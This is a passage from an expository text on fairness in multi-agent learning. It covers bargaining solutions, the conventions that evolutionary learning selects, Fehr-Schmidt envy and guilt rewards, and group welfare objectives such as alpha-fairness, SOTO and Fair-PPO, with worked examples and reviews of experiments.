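One objection to this testing is that people's behaviour does not determine what is fair. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) make a practical version of this argument in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*. Human negotiators give too much weight to first offers and to losses, and they often accept an early deal when a better one is available. A model trained to imitate them learns the same habits. Singh and colleagues add that models trained on past bargaining can reproduce its inequalities between demographic groups.

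As a remedy, they trained a model to generate divisions and corrected its output towards the Nash solution by penalising payoffs below the disagreement point and divisions with a low Nash product. On two collections of human negotiations, the model scored 54% and 89% on a measure of efficiency based on the Nash solution, 20 to 60 percentage points higher than models without the corrections. It never gave anyone less than their disagreement payoff.

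This objection combines two complaints that a designer should keep separate. If negotiators overlook an agreement that both would prefer, the one they reach is a poor target on almost any view of fairness. But negotiators can also miss the Nash solution because they wanted a different division, and a score that measures closeness to the Nash solution counts that as a failure by definition. The farmers in Paris and Tokyo, who could see each other's payoffs, divided almost everything when they agreed, yet many of their agreements were far from the Nash solution. In the two collections that Singh and colleagues used, negotiators knew only their own priorities, so it is unsurprising that they missed opportunities for mutual gain.

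The objection also applies mainly to bargaining, while much of the evidence against the axioms comes from judges. What bargainers agree to depends on deadlines, fallback options and fear of refusal, as well as any views they have about fairness. De Clippel and Rozen's judges were not bargaining and had no share of the money at stake, so self-interest cannot explain why their choices departed from the Shapley value. They also had to divide the whole amount, so a model could not learn to waste money from their choices.

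Impartial people can still make mistakes. The online workers who favoured player A for having the highest solo earnings may have believed that people are entitled to what they could earn alone, or they may have taken a shortcut and not studied the rest of the table. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, but a designer could by showing participants that B's partnerships made up for A's solo earnings. If participants still favoured A, their choice would be better evidence of a principle. If most changed their minds, their first answers would be a poor reason to give up the axiom. Judges may also share the prejudices of their society, which these experiments could not detect because the players were anonymous or fictional.

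By this standard, the case against the null player axiom is fairly strong. Judges with no stake violated it, bargainers violated it at their own expense, and many of the students rejected it when asked directly. The case against additivity is weaker. The averages satisfied it for one group of judges but not for another, and most of the students said they agreed with linearity even though their bargains did not fit it.

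Defenders of the axioms can accept these findings and still use the Shapley value, for example to divide costs between companies that have agreed to pay by contribution. But they can no longer claim that most people would recognise its division as fair. Anyone who wants human practice to set the standard has to specify whose practice and in what role, such as bargainer or impartial judge, because a rule that predicts what a bargainer will do may be a poor guide to what an impartial judge would choose.

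## Find out which division the learning process selects

Agents that learn from each other will settle on some division, whatever standard the designer prefers. Suppose two companies run many copies of the two agents in the Bach and Stravinsky game, with no group objective, and each round randomly pairs copies of agent 1 with copies of agent 2. Both agents in a pair get nothing if their choices differ, so once nearly all of one side makes the same choice, the other side does best by making it too. The population soon reaches a convention, a state in which everyone makes the same choice. The starting point determines which convention the population reaches first, but over very long periods the agents' mistakes determine which one lasts.

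### Counting the mistakes that end a convention

Peyton Young analysed this process in 1998 with the contract game. Each player names an agreement from a list. If two matched players name the same one, they receive its payoffs, and otherwise both get nothing. The Bach and Stravinsky game is a contract game with two agreements. Each round has four steps:

1. Some agents, picked at random, get a chance to change their choice.
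2. Most of them play a best response, the agreement with the highest expected payoff given what the other side played in the previous round.
3. Now and then, one of them plays something else, by mistake or as an experiment.
4. Chance pairs the agents and they collect their payoffs.

A convention would last forever without the third step, which ends it when enough agents on one side err together to change the other side's best response.

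When everyone plays B, the payoffs are (4, 1). If a third of agent 1's copies play S by mistake, a copy of agent 2 expects 2 × 1/3 from S and 1 × 2/3 from B. These are equal, so one more mistake makes S the better choice. For S to become the better choice for agent 1's copies, two thirds of agent 2's copies would have to err first. In the other convention, where everyone plays S and the payoffs are (2, 2), mistakes by a third of agent 2's copies are enough to move agent 1's copies to B. Each convention can therefore break down when a third of one side errs, so neither lasts longer than the other.

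In most games, some conventions take more simultaneous mistakes to leave than others. Small differences matter a great deal because, if each agent errs with a small probability ε, the chance of k mistakes at once is roughly proportional to ε^k. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time at the convention that is hardest to leave, which is called stochastically stable.

### Four kinds of mistake, four solutions

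Hwang, Lim and colleagues, in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, examined how the result depends on two assumptions about agents' mistakes. The first is how likely each mistake is. Either all mistakes are equally likely, or a mistake's probability falls exponentially with the payoff the agent loses by making it, as in the logit choice rule. The second is whether agents can err in any direction or only by asking for more than their best response would give them. Hwang and colleagues call mistakes of the latter kind intentional.

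| | Agents err in any direction | Agents err only by asking for more |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes equally likely | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash |
| Costlier mistakes rarer | Logit solution (new) | Egalitarian |

Young proved the result in the top left cell, and Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010) proved the one in the top right in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*. Hwang and colleagues later added the bottom row. The results hold when the two populations are large and equal in size, the possible agreements are numerous and closely spaced, and mistakes are very rare.

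Suppose side 1 receives t and side 2 receives 1 − t²/4. Side 1 can get at most 2, and side 2 can get at most 1.

| Solution | Side 1 | Side 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1.236 | 0.618 |
| Nash | 1.155 | 0.667 |
| Logit | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| Egalitarian | 0.828 | 0.828 |

When all mistakes are equally likely and can go in any direction, the most disruptive ones are offers that give the other side its best possible payoff. Side 2 abandons a convention once a fraction f/(f + 1) of side 1 makes such offers, where f is side 2's current payoff. Side 1 abandons it once a fraction t/(t + 2) of side 2 does the same, where t is side 1's current payoff. The lower of the two thresholds is highest when both sides get the same fraction of their best payoff, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Leaving that convention takes mistakes by 38% of one side, compared with 29% for the egalitarian one.

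If agents err only by asking for more, they are most likely to leave a convention by a small step. Side 2 gives way once slightly over half of side 1 ask for slightly more than t. How far over half depends on the percentage of its payoff that side 2 would lose by giving way. The most durable convention is the one at which either side would lose the same percentage of its payoff by giving way a small step, and it also maximizes the product of the payoffs. The differences in durability are tiny. With agreements 0.1 apart and 100 agents on each side, it takes 53 mistakes to leave the conventions at t = 1.1 and t = 1.2, and 52 to leave their neighbours at 1.0 and 1.3.

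When mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, a convention's stability depends mainly on how much each erring agent gives up, which is its current payoff. The number of mistakes matters little, because ambitious mistakes must always reach about half of one side to overturn a convention. The poorer side has less to lose and experiments more, so the convention that lasts longest is the egalitarian solution, which makes the poorer side's payoff as high as possible.

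Both effects operate in the remaining cell. The poorer side still makes mistakes more readily, but its mistakes are now generous offers, and fewer of them are needed when the richer side's best possible payoff is much higher than its current one. The logit solution maximises the Nash product divided by the larger of t + 2 and f + 1, where each sum adds one side's payoff to its best possible payoff.

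The two features of the mistakes also determine which axioms the outcome satisfies. If agents make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff, their behaviour depends on the size of the payoffs. The outcome then changes with the units used to measure payoffs, which violates scale invariance. If agents can err in any direction, the outcome depends on extreme offers that nobody uses, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

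In the Bach and Stravinsky game, the two conventions tie in every one of the four cells except the egalitarian one. In that cell, the population leaves (4, 1) only if two thirds of agent 2's copies make a mistake that loses them 1 each, and it leaves (2, 2) only if two thirds of agent 1's copies make a mistake that loses them 2 each. The population therefore spends most of its time at (2, 2).

### Who pushes, and how many they are

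Naidu and colleagues argue that ambitious mistakes, in which agents only ask for more, describe history better than unrestricted ones. When any mistake is possible, the side that loses from a change brings it about by mistakenly making generous offers. With only ambitious mistakes, the side that would gain brings it about, which is closer to how workers won collective bargaining or tenants won better crop shares.

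Their example has three possible agreements, with payoffs of (5, 60), (12, 20) and (36, 1) to the two sides. If agents err in any direction, the population settles on (12, 20), which gives each side a third of its best payoff. If agents err only by asking for more, it settles on (5, 60), the agreement with the highest product of payoffs. Moving the population from (12, 20) to (5, 60) requires 71% of the second side to hold out for 60, while moving it back requires 75% of the first side to hold out for 12. Changing only how agents err therefore reduces the first side's payoff by more than half, from 12 to 5.

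Naidu and colleagues also found that smaller groups do better when mistakes are ambitious. Suppose company 1 runs 30 copies of its agent and company 2 runs 60. Leaving (2, 2) then requires 20 of agent 1's copies to make mistakes, while leaving (4, 1) requires 40 of agent 2's copies to do so. The first is much more likely, so the population ends up at (4, 1), which favours the company with fewer copies. It is hard to think of a view of fairness that would justify paying a company more because it runs fewer copies.

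### What people's mistakes look like

To find out which cell describes people, Hwang and colleagues had 100 students in Hong Kong play a contract game with five agreements. Each of the five sessions had ten players on each side and ran for 200 rounds. The students saw their own payoffs and what the other side had chosen in the previous round, but not the other side's payoffs. More than 90% of choices were best responses. Of the 1,012 that were not, 844 (83%) could be read as asking for more.

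That figure has to be compared with what random deviation would produce, because many deviations came from players for whom most of the other agreements paid better. From the counts that Hwang and colleagues report, players who deviated at random would have appeared ambitious about 62% of the time, and the observed figure is still clearly higher. Players also deviated less often when they stood to lose more. Those on the first side departed from their best response 11% of the time when it was the second agreement, but only 2% when it was the fourth, which paid them more.

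Hwang and colleagues conclude that the egalitarian solution is the most likely long-run norm of the four. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the theorem for the egalitarian solution assumes that agents never err by asking for less. If even a small, fixed share of mistakes go the other way, the process selects the logit solution instead as mistakes become rare. In the experiment, up to 17% of mistakes did. Both results describe the limit of rare mistakes, so neither may be a good guide at the error rates of real people.

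The sessions were also far too short to test the prediction directly. Three settled on the Nash agreement, one on the egalitarian agreement and one on the agreement closest to both the Kalai-Smorodinsky and logit solutions. Hwang and colleagues rightly infer nothing about the long run from these results. In three pilot sessions, players could see both sides' payoffs, and all three sessions reached the egalitarian agreement within a few rounds, much like the farmers in Paris and Tokyo who equalised their incomes. The players probably held that norm before the experiment began.

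The long run can be far longer than a training run. Suppose 100 agents on each side all revise their choices every round and err 1% of the time. In the worked case above, the egalitarian convention is among the easier ones to leave when any mistake is possible, but leaving it would still require 30 agents on one side to err in the same round. The chance of that is below one in 10³⁴ per round, so training would end long before it happened, at whichever convention the agents reached first.

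### Change the game and the answer changes

Five years before his contract game, Young had reached a different answer with the Nash demand game, in which each player names an amount and both receive what they asked for if the amounts are jointly feasible. When mistakes in any direction are equally likely, the demand game selects the Nash solution, while the contract game selects Kalai-Smorodinsky. The games differ only when a player asks for too little. That player gets nothing in the contract game but still gets paid in the demand game, where lowering a demand is therefore a safe reply to uncertainty. This makes the demand game behave as if mistakes were ambitious. Naidu and colleagues confirmed that the demand game selects the Nash solution when mistakes actually are ambitious.

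Bruner, in *Nash, bargaining and evolution*, studied problems in which the two parties are in different positions, which earlier evolutionary work on fairness had mostly left out. Evolution strongly tended to produce divisions that fit the Nash solution. Bruner also found that it matters whether the feasible set is comprehensive, meaning it includes the wasteful outcomes reached by lowering someone's payoff.

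The Nash solution loses this advantage when the competitors in the evolutionary process are whole norms that can guide behaviour across many different problems. *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms* (2020) models this kind of competition, and in its model the utilitarian solution has a stability that other arrangements lack. In Bruner and O'Connor's (2016) models of academic collaboration, the less powerful partner, who has more to lose if a project fails, can end up with the worse deal.

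### The equal split and its critics

Philosophers have used similar models to explain why people find an equal split obvious. Brian Skyrms studied a demand game in which two people divide a cake that neither has a special claim to. Strategies that earn more become more common, as in the replicator dynamics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), populations that started from random mixtures of demands reached the equal split about 62% of the time.

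In the other runs, the population got stuck in a mixture of greedy and modest players. Suppose half the players demand two thirds of the cake and half demand one third. Greedy players succeed only against modest ones, so they average 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3, which is also what modest players get. A newcomer who demands half also succeeds only against modest players and averages 1/4, so fair demands die out. A third of the cake goes to waste, but no individual can gain by changing. LSE's *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* explains that demanding half is special because it is the only demand that divides the cake exactly when everyone makes it.

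Skyrms found that fair division becomes almost certain if players tend to meet their own kind. If each player meets its own type with an extra probability ε and otherwise meets someone at random, greedy players meet each other more often, so the stable mixture of greedy and modest players contains more modest ones. In that mixture, a newcomer who demands half meets a modest player half the time and another fair player with probability ε. The newcomer averages 1/4 + ε/2, which exceeds the 1/3 that greedy and modest players average once ε is above 1/6. This agrees with Skyrms's simulations, in which the greedy-modest mixture had virtually disappeared at ε = 0.2. In 1999, Jason Alexander and Skyrms suggested that such meetings could arise naturally when players bargain with their neighbours and copy the successful ones.

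D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, objected that players who can influence whom they meet would not all seek out their own kind. Fair players have a reason to, but modest players receive a payoff whoever they meet, and greedy players want to avoid each other. When they gave only the fair players a tendency of 0.2 to meet their own kind, the greedy-modest mixture returned. By the calculation above, fair newcomers would then need an ε above 1/3. Letting greedy players avoid each other to the same degree made the set of starting points that led to the mixture about 67% larger, and adding a payoff penalty for being choosy enlarged it by another 13%.

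In *Reply to critics* (1999), Skyrms defended the replicator dynamics as a model of imitation. This is a fair defence of the equations, but the objection is about who meets whom, which varies from case to case. Copies of one program that run on neighbouring machines may well meet each other. Agents that pick their trading partners are closer to what D'Arms and colleagues describe, and a designer should not count on them to reach equal shares.

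### Selfish learning against a rule that values fairness

In all these models, the agents' strategies change but their objective stays the same. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) lets the objective evolve too. Two players play a repeated game, each with a strategy that gives the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. From time to time, a player considers a slightly different strategy. A selfish learner adopts the new strategy if it would raise the learner's own payoff.

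The rival rule, fairness-mediated team learning, has two objectives. When the players' payoffs are close together, the learner usually adopts changes that raise their sum. When the payoffs are far apart, it usually adopts changes that narrow the gap. McAvoy and colleagues tested both rules in a Prisoner's Dilemma where a player can pay 1 to give the other player 2. Two selfish learners mostly ended up defecting and cooperated in only about 6% of runs. When only one of them switched to the team rule, most pairs cooperated.

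The team learner achieves this by changing which action gives its partner the highest payoff. If both players defect, their payoffs are equal, so the team learner starts to cooperate occasionally to raise the sum. If it comes to cooperate mainly after its partner has cooperated, cooperation becomes the partner's best reply. The learner needs both objectives. One trained only to raise the sum cooperated unconditionally and was exploited by its partner, while one trained only to equalize payoffs reached equal but low payoffs.

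McAvoy and colleagues then let the two learning rules compete in a population, with the more successful rule spreading. Which rule won depended on how long players learned before their payoffs counted. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won. After about 60 steps, the team rule took over, even when it started with only one player in a thousand. The same happened in the other versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma they tried, in the stag hunt and in some snowdrift games.

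One exception is the hero game, a symmetric relative of Bach and Stravinsky in which each player prefers a different one of two good outcomes. Two selfish learners usually settle on one of these outcomes and achieve the highest possible average payoff, but the same player always gets more. A team learner would make them take turns, but that doesn't raise the average, so the team rule has no advantage and cannot spread. Evolution favoured the team rule where selfish learners risked ending at a wasteful outcome, whereas in the hero game the only issue is who gets more. A designer choosing between outcomes like (4, 1) and (2, 2) faces a problem closer to the hero game.

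McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent they didn't know was a computer program. Each participant faced one of two programs, and would have earned the most against either by always cooperating. Cooperating with the generous program also led to equal payoffs, but the more people cooperated with the extortionate program, the further they fell behind it. Cooperation began at about 31% in both groups. By the last three rounds, it had risen to 85.4% against the generous program but only to 33.3% against the extortionate one.

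Selfish learning does not explain that gap. A dislike of unequal payoffs would explain it, but participants may also have held back hoping to teach a stubborn opponent to behave better. When people knew they were playing against a computer, the gap disappeared, which fits either explanation.

### Fairness and rare offers in the ultimatum game

In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) gave Q-learning agents two objectives. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of how valuable each action has proved in each situation. The agents played the ultimatum game in fixed roles. The proposer offered 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the total, and the responder chose one of the same three numbers as the lowest offer it would accept. Each agent kept one table for its own payoff and another for fairness, which recorded a bonus r whenever the two players'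 payoffs were equal. It chose actions by combining the tables, with weight ω on fairness and 1 − ω on payoff.

With no weight on fairness, proposers already offered half about 85% of the time, and as the weight rose, they almost always did. Responders behaved less predictably. With r = 0.2, they mostly insisted on half at a fairness weight of 0.2, mostly accepted low offers at 0.5, and mostly insisted on half again at 0.8.

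A short calculation explains the second reversal. By then the proposer nearly always offers half, so the responder's threshold matters only when the proposer explores. The proposer explored in 1% of rounds and picked one of the three offers at random, so a low offer arrived this way about once in 300 rounds. Accepting it gives the responder 0.3 but no fairness bonus, for a weighted value of 0.3(1 − ω). Refusing leaves both agents with nothing, which counts as equal and so earns the fairness bonus, worth 0.2ω. Refusing is therefore better when ω exceeds 0.6, which lies between the two weights at which Zhang and colleagues observed opposite behaviour. The responder's apparent principle is thus a response to the proposer's random exploration.

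At a weight of 1, responders no longer preferred any threshold, even one that rejects an even split.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the proposer cared only about its own payoff and remembered only its own previous offer. With no weight on fairness, the agents no longer reached the equal split and both converged on the low offer. Putting enough weight on the responder's fairness table restored the equal split. The outcome therefore depended as much on what an agent could observe as on its objective.

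### Exploration settings as a choice of fairness rule

Exploration in reinforcement learning resembles the mistakes in these models. With ε-greedy exploration, an agent takes a random action in a fixed fraction of cases, as in the top row of the two-by-two table. With softmax exploration, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its estimated value, as in the bottom row. Engineers usually choose between the two for speed or convenience, but in a game with several good outcomes, their choice may also determine which division the agents learn.

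Softmax exploration also makes the division depend on the reward units again. Suppose two large populations of agents divide a pie and make softmax mistakes in any direction. If both sides use the same reward scale, the logit solution gives each half. If the developer multiplies side 1's rewards by 1.1, side 1's share falls to about 43%. Each mistake now loses side 1 more reward on its new scale, so it makes fewer mistakes and puts less pressure on the other side. Lowering side 1's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, by about 9% would have the same effect.

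The theorems are a reason to check for this problem, but they may not predict how a given training run will end. They assume large populations that respond to the previous round and almost never err, while a typical training run has a few agents with long memories and exploration that fades over time. A designer can test for the problem by training the same agents with both kinds of exploration, from several starting conventions and with one side's rewards rescaled. If the final division changes, the exploration settings are part of the objective, and whoever approves the objective should see them.

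It is useful to know where a learning process ends. If agents keep drifting away from a target, holding them there will take effort, and a designer may reasonably prefer a slightly less attractive target where they stay without intervention. But a division is not fair just because agents drift towards it. In these models, a side gained by running fewer copies, by experimenting more or by having less to lose, and anyone defending the resulting division has to explain why any of those should count. They cannot appeal to evolution in general, because different models have favoured the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian solutions. If training selects a division the designer cannot justify, what the agents are rewarded for has to change.

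## Write fairness into the agents' rewards

A designer who wants a different division can give each agent social preferences, so that its reward depends on others' payoffs as well as its own, or train all the agents on one welfare function. A company that controls only its own agent can give it social preferences but can't train the whole group on one welfare function.

### Envy and guilt in one agent's reward

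The best-known formula for social preferences comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who published it in 1999 to account for people who give up money to make an outcome more equal. With n players and payoffs x, the utility of player i is:

uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0), where both sums run over all the other players j.

The envy weight α sets how much a player minds being behind, and the guilt weight β sets how much it minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people mind being behind more than being ahead, so α is usually larger than β.

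In the ultimatum game, suppose the proposer offers the responder a share x of the total, where x is less than half. The proposer is then ahead by 1 − 2x, so accepting is worth x − α(1 − 2x) to the responder, while refusing is worth nothing. The responder accepts if x is at least α/(1 + 2α). This smallest acceptable share is 27% when α = 0.6 and 40% when α = 2, and it stays below half however large α is. For the proposer, each extra unit it keeps increases its lead by two, so guilt reduces the value of that unit to 1 − 2β. If β is above 1/2, the proposer offers half even to someone who would accept less.

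In the Bach and Stravinsky game, agent 1 gets 3 more than agent 2 when both play B, so that outcome is worth 4 − 3β to agent 1. Both playing S gives each agent 2, so agent 1 prefers that only if β exceeds 2/3. Even then, both playing B is still an equilibrium, so learning may stop there.

Envy in agent 2 has a stronger effect. The outcome (4, 1) is worth 1 − 3α to agent 2, which is negative once α exceeds 1/3. Agent 2 then prefers getting nothing, so S is its best choice whatever agent 1 does, and (2, 2) is the only equilibrium. But if agent 1 keeps playing B anyway, both agents get nothing in every round.

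### Agents that learned with envy and guilt

In *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) gave this formula to simple learning agents. Each agent drew a random demand from a bell curve, compared it with the curve's average, and shifted the curve towards whichever had earned more. The agents divided 100 units with α = 0.6, and a responder refused any offer that gave it negative utility. With β = 0.3, the proposer learned to give away 27.7 units on average, close to the predicted 27.3. With β = 0.7, it gave away half. When the responder could not refuse, the proposer with β = 0.3 kept everything.

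De Jong and colleagues described the agents' solutions as human, but in the two-player ultimatum game the agents matched the formula better than they matched people, who offer about 40% on average. The agents also started from an equal split or another acceptable division, because they could learn nothing if somebody refused at the start.

The formula leaves out other motives that de Jong and colleagues list. People offer less to partners who are already wealthier. They also return kindness and punish unfairness, even when doing so leaves them worse off and they will never meet the other person again. An agent that looks only at final payoffs cannot tell whether a partner got more through greed or luck.

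*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to longer games with five agents. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch stripped of all its apples never grows back. In both games, an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50. Because agents collect apples at different times, the researchers compared running totals of reward that gave less weight to older rewards.

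In Cleanup, two agents in groups of five guilty agents consistently cleaned the river, and the group collected far more than selfish learners did. Envy did not help, because fining someone does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent in a group of five protected the apples by fining those who took too many. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy or guilt signal, its benefit disappeared. This suggests that the signal helped mainly by giving agents early feedback about harm that would otherwise show up much later.

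Cleanup has since become a common test for cooperation, but much of the later work scores whole episodes with a welfare function instead of comparing agents at each moment.

### One welfare function for the whole group

In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020) require a fair welfare function to be impartial, to rise whenever someone gains and nobody loses, and to rise when a better-off party gives part of its lead to a worse-off one. Two families of functions have these properties.

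The generalised Gini function sorts the payoffs from lowest to highest and adds them up with decreasing weights, so the worst-off agent counts most. With two agents, it is the lower payoff plus w times the higher one, where w is between 0 and 1. In the running example, this gives 1 + 4w for (4, 1) and 2 + 2w for (2, 2), so it ranks (2, 2) higher when w is below 1/2. If a shared coin selects B with probability p, the value is 2 + 2w + (2w − 1)p, so the best p is 0 or 1, except at w = 1/2, where every p is equally good.

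Alpha-fairness adds up u^(1 − a)/(1 − a) over the parties, where u is a party's payoff. (The literature writes a as α, but it is a different quantity from the envy weight.) At a = 0 this is the sum of payoffs. At a = 1 it becomes the sum of their logarithms, which ranks outcomes as the Nash product does when the disagreement payoffs are zero. Without a coin, (4, 1) scores higher when a is below 1, (2, 2) scores higher when a is above 1, and they tie at a = 1. With a coin, the best p falls gradually as a rises.

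| a | Best p | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 3.12 | 1.44 | 4.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 2.49 | 1.76 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 2.19 | 1.91 | 4.09 |
| No upper limit | approaches 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Alpha-fairness is easier to adjust for a designer who wants to trade off equality against the total in small steps. With the Gini function, a small change in w can flip the result in this game from one extreme to the other.

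Zimmer and colleagues trained agents on both functions with a method called SOTO, which gives each agent two policies. The self-interested policy learns to serve the agent's own users. The second policy learns to raise group welfare, using the first policy's suggestions and information about how neighbouring agents are doing. Agents mostly use the self-interested policy early on and stop using it halfway through training. The reasoning is that they must know how to earn rewards before they can share them. In a game where agents that collect more also become faster, SOTO achieved a higher total and more equality than training on the same welfare function without the self-interested policy. It also achieved the lowest waiting times in a simulation of nine traffic lights.

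The settings in these experiments favoured equality less strongly than the word "fair" may suggest. Each Gini weight was half the one before, so w = 1/2 for two agents, and (4, 1) ties with (2, 2). The other setting, a = 0.9, would slightly favour (4, 1). Researchers have continued to use Gini objectives, and *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 application to decentralised traffic control.

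### Logarithms of whole returns

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, combine social preferences with a welfare function. They object that most fairness rewards depend on the particular environment and reward fair behaviour at each moment rather than over the whole episode. Each of their agents maximises the logarithm of its own expected return plus an altruism level times the sum of the logarithms of the other agents' expected returns. At level 0 each agent is selfish, and at level 1 all agents maximise the same sum of logarithms.

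They take the logarithm after averaging over everything that may happen from a given starting position. Luck within an episode can therefore even out, but a good starting position in one episode does not make up for a bad one in another.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when the altruism level reaches log(T/R)/log(R/S), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and S the payoff for cooperating against a defector. If these are 6, 4 and 1, the threshold is 0.29. Adding 9 to every payoff doesn't change a selfish player's choices, but it raises the threshold to 0.55 because it changes the ratios between payoffs. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, agent 1 prefers (4, 1) at every altruism level below 1 and is indifferent at level 1.

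Because of the logarithm, an agent updating its policy weights a change in another agent's reward by the altruism level divided by that other agent's expected return. An extra apple for an agent that expects 2 apples therefore counts ten times as much as one for an agent that expects 20. Xu and colleagues built this rule into two standard algorithms, including PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far a policy can change in one update. They tested both in Cleanup with seven agents, each with its own neural networks. The episodes lasted only 100 steps, so agents that started near the apples had a clear advantage.

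With PPO at altruism level 1, the seven agents together collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, and each got a similar amount. When the agents maximised the ordinary sum instead, they collected about 40, and only two learned to harvest. Their Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was close to 0.8.

A perfectly trained group would collect at least as many apples under the sum as under any other objective, so the 40 apples reflect a failure of training. Fairness therefore cannot raise the total in general, though it seems to have tripled it here. Xu and colleagues plausibly attribute the failure to the usual credit problem with shared rewards, which dividing by expected returns makes less severe. They suggest repeating the comparison with stronger algorithms for the sum.

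The benefit also depended on the altruism level. With PPO, level 0.7 gave the largest harvest, level 0.2 gave less, and level 1 did worst on harvest and equality. With the other algorithm, whose training was unstable, 0.5 was best. The Gini index under PPO stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 at all levels, perhaps because apples were plentiful. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that seven agents put little pressure on the supply and propose a test with scarcer apples. They have no proof that either algorithm converges.

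### A penalty for the gap between groups

*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of unfairness, in which one group gets less because of a characteristic that should not matter, such as a physical impairment. Its method, Fair-PPO, subtracts a penalty from the usual PPO objective. In its simplest form, the penalty is a weighted sum of the gap between the groups' average rewards in the last episode and the gap between the future rewards that the agents predict for each group. Other versions compare only people with the same legitimate needs, or compare rewards with what they would be if everyone's impairment status were reversed.

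If each group had one member, subtracting the gap in rewards would amount to the Fehr-Schmidt formula with equal weights on envy and guilt. But the printed objective doesn't make clear how this penalty reaches the policy, so anyone who reuses the method should check the code. Past rewards are already fixed when the policy changes, so subtracting their gap does not by itself show the agent which actions to change. An agent may also be able to narrow the predicted gap by changing its predictions instead of its behaviour.

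La Malfa and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two weights in two environments. In a berry-growing game, half the agents could move only every second turn. Some combinations narrowed the gap between fast and slow agents, but these generally reduced reward more. The agents with the smallest gaps spent much of their time ripening bushes, which mostly helps others, while those with larger gaps spent more time eating.

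The other environment simulates a hospital where three learning agents send patients to wards, assign escorts and move doctors. About 300 patients arrive each day, and those with impaired mobility move slowly and need an escort. The penalty applies to the gap between patients with and without impairments, so it protects patients rather than the learning agents. The table compares Fair-PPO with plain PPO, SOTO and FEN, an older method in which each agent switches between serving itself and acting fairly. The two numbers after Fair-PPO are the weights on past and predicted gaps.

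| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in average reward | Minutes waiting for an escort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 105.92 | 6.83 | 3.94 |
| Fair-PPO (0.25, 0.25) | 105.74 | 6.98 | 4.01 |
| Fair-PPO (0.25, 0.5) | 105.84 | 6.62 | 3.94 |
| Fair-PPO (0.5, 0.25) | 68.69 | 5.31 | 4.07 |
| FEN | 223.17 | 11.76 | 4.54 |
| SOTO | 240.03 | 9.10 | 4.51 |

The fairest setting reduced the gap by 22% but treated 35% fewer patients than plain PPO. Another setting reduced the gap by 3% while treating almost as many patients as plain PPO, and a third setting widened it slightly. SOTO left a larger gap than plain PPO but treated more than twice as many patients.

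The 35% is a poor estimate of how much the fairness penalty reduces the number of patients treated. In a separate comparison of gaps within priority groups, plain PPO treated only 63.85 patients a day, and the Fair-PPO versions treated about the same number. Plain PPO's results therefore varied between the two comparisons by more than the apparent effect of the penalty. The agents were also far from competent, since every method sent roughly half the patients or more to the wrong ward. The trade-off might be much smaller, or different, in a well-trained hospital system.

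### How fairness rewards go wrong

An agent can reduce a penalty on inequality by destroying value. In a two-player game, an agent that is ahead and has a guilt weight β above 1 gains β − 1 for every unit of its own payoff that it throws away. An envious agent can gain by destroying the payoff of an agent that is ahead of it. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with an envy weight of α = 5. In a group of five, each apple by which another agent leads then subtracts 1.25 per step from an envious agent's reward for as long as the apple stays in the running totals. It soon becomes worthwhile for the envious agent to give up 1 to fine the other agent, although this reduces their combined payoff by 51. The envious agents in Harvest preserved the apples but lost a large amount of reward to fines.

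If the total and the gap both fall, the gap may have narrowed only because some parties became worse off, and the payoff of the worst-off party usually shows whether this happened. In the hospital, the gap was smallest under the setting that treated the fewest patients, and patients who needed an escort waited slightly longer than under plain PPO. FEN had the smallest gap in the berry game because its agents ate the berries early and ran out of food. A welfare function that rises whenever anyone gains cannot give a higher score to an outcome that leaves everyone worse off, which is a good reason to use one instead of a penalty on gaps. The designer should still report the total, because a high value of a can sacrifice much of the total for a small gain to the worst-off.

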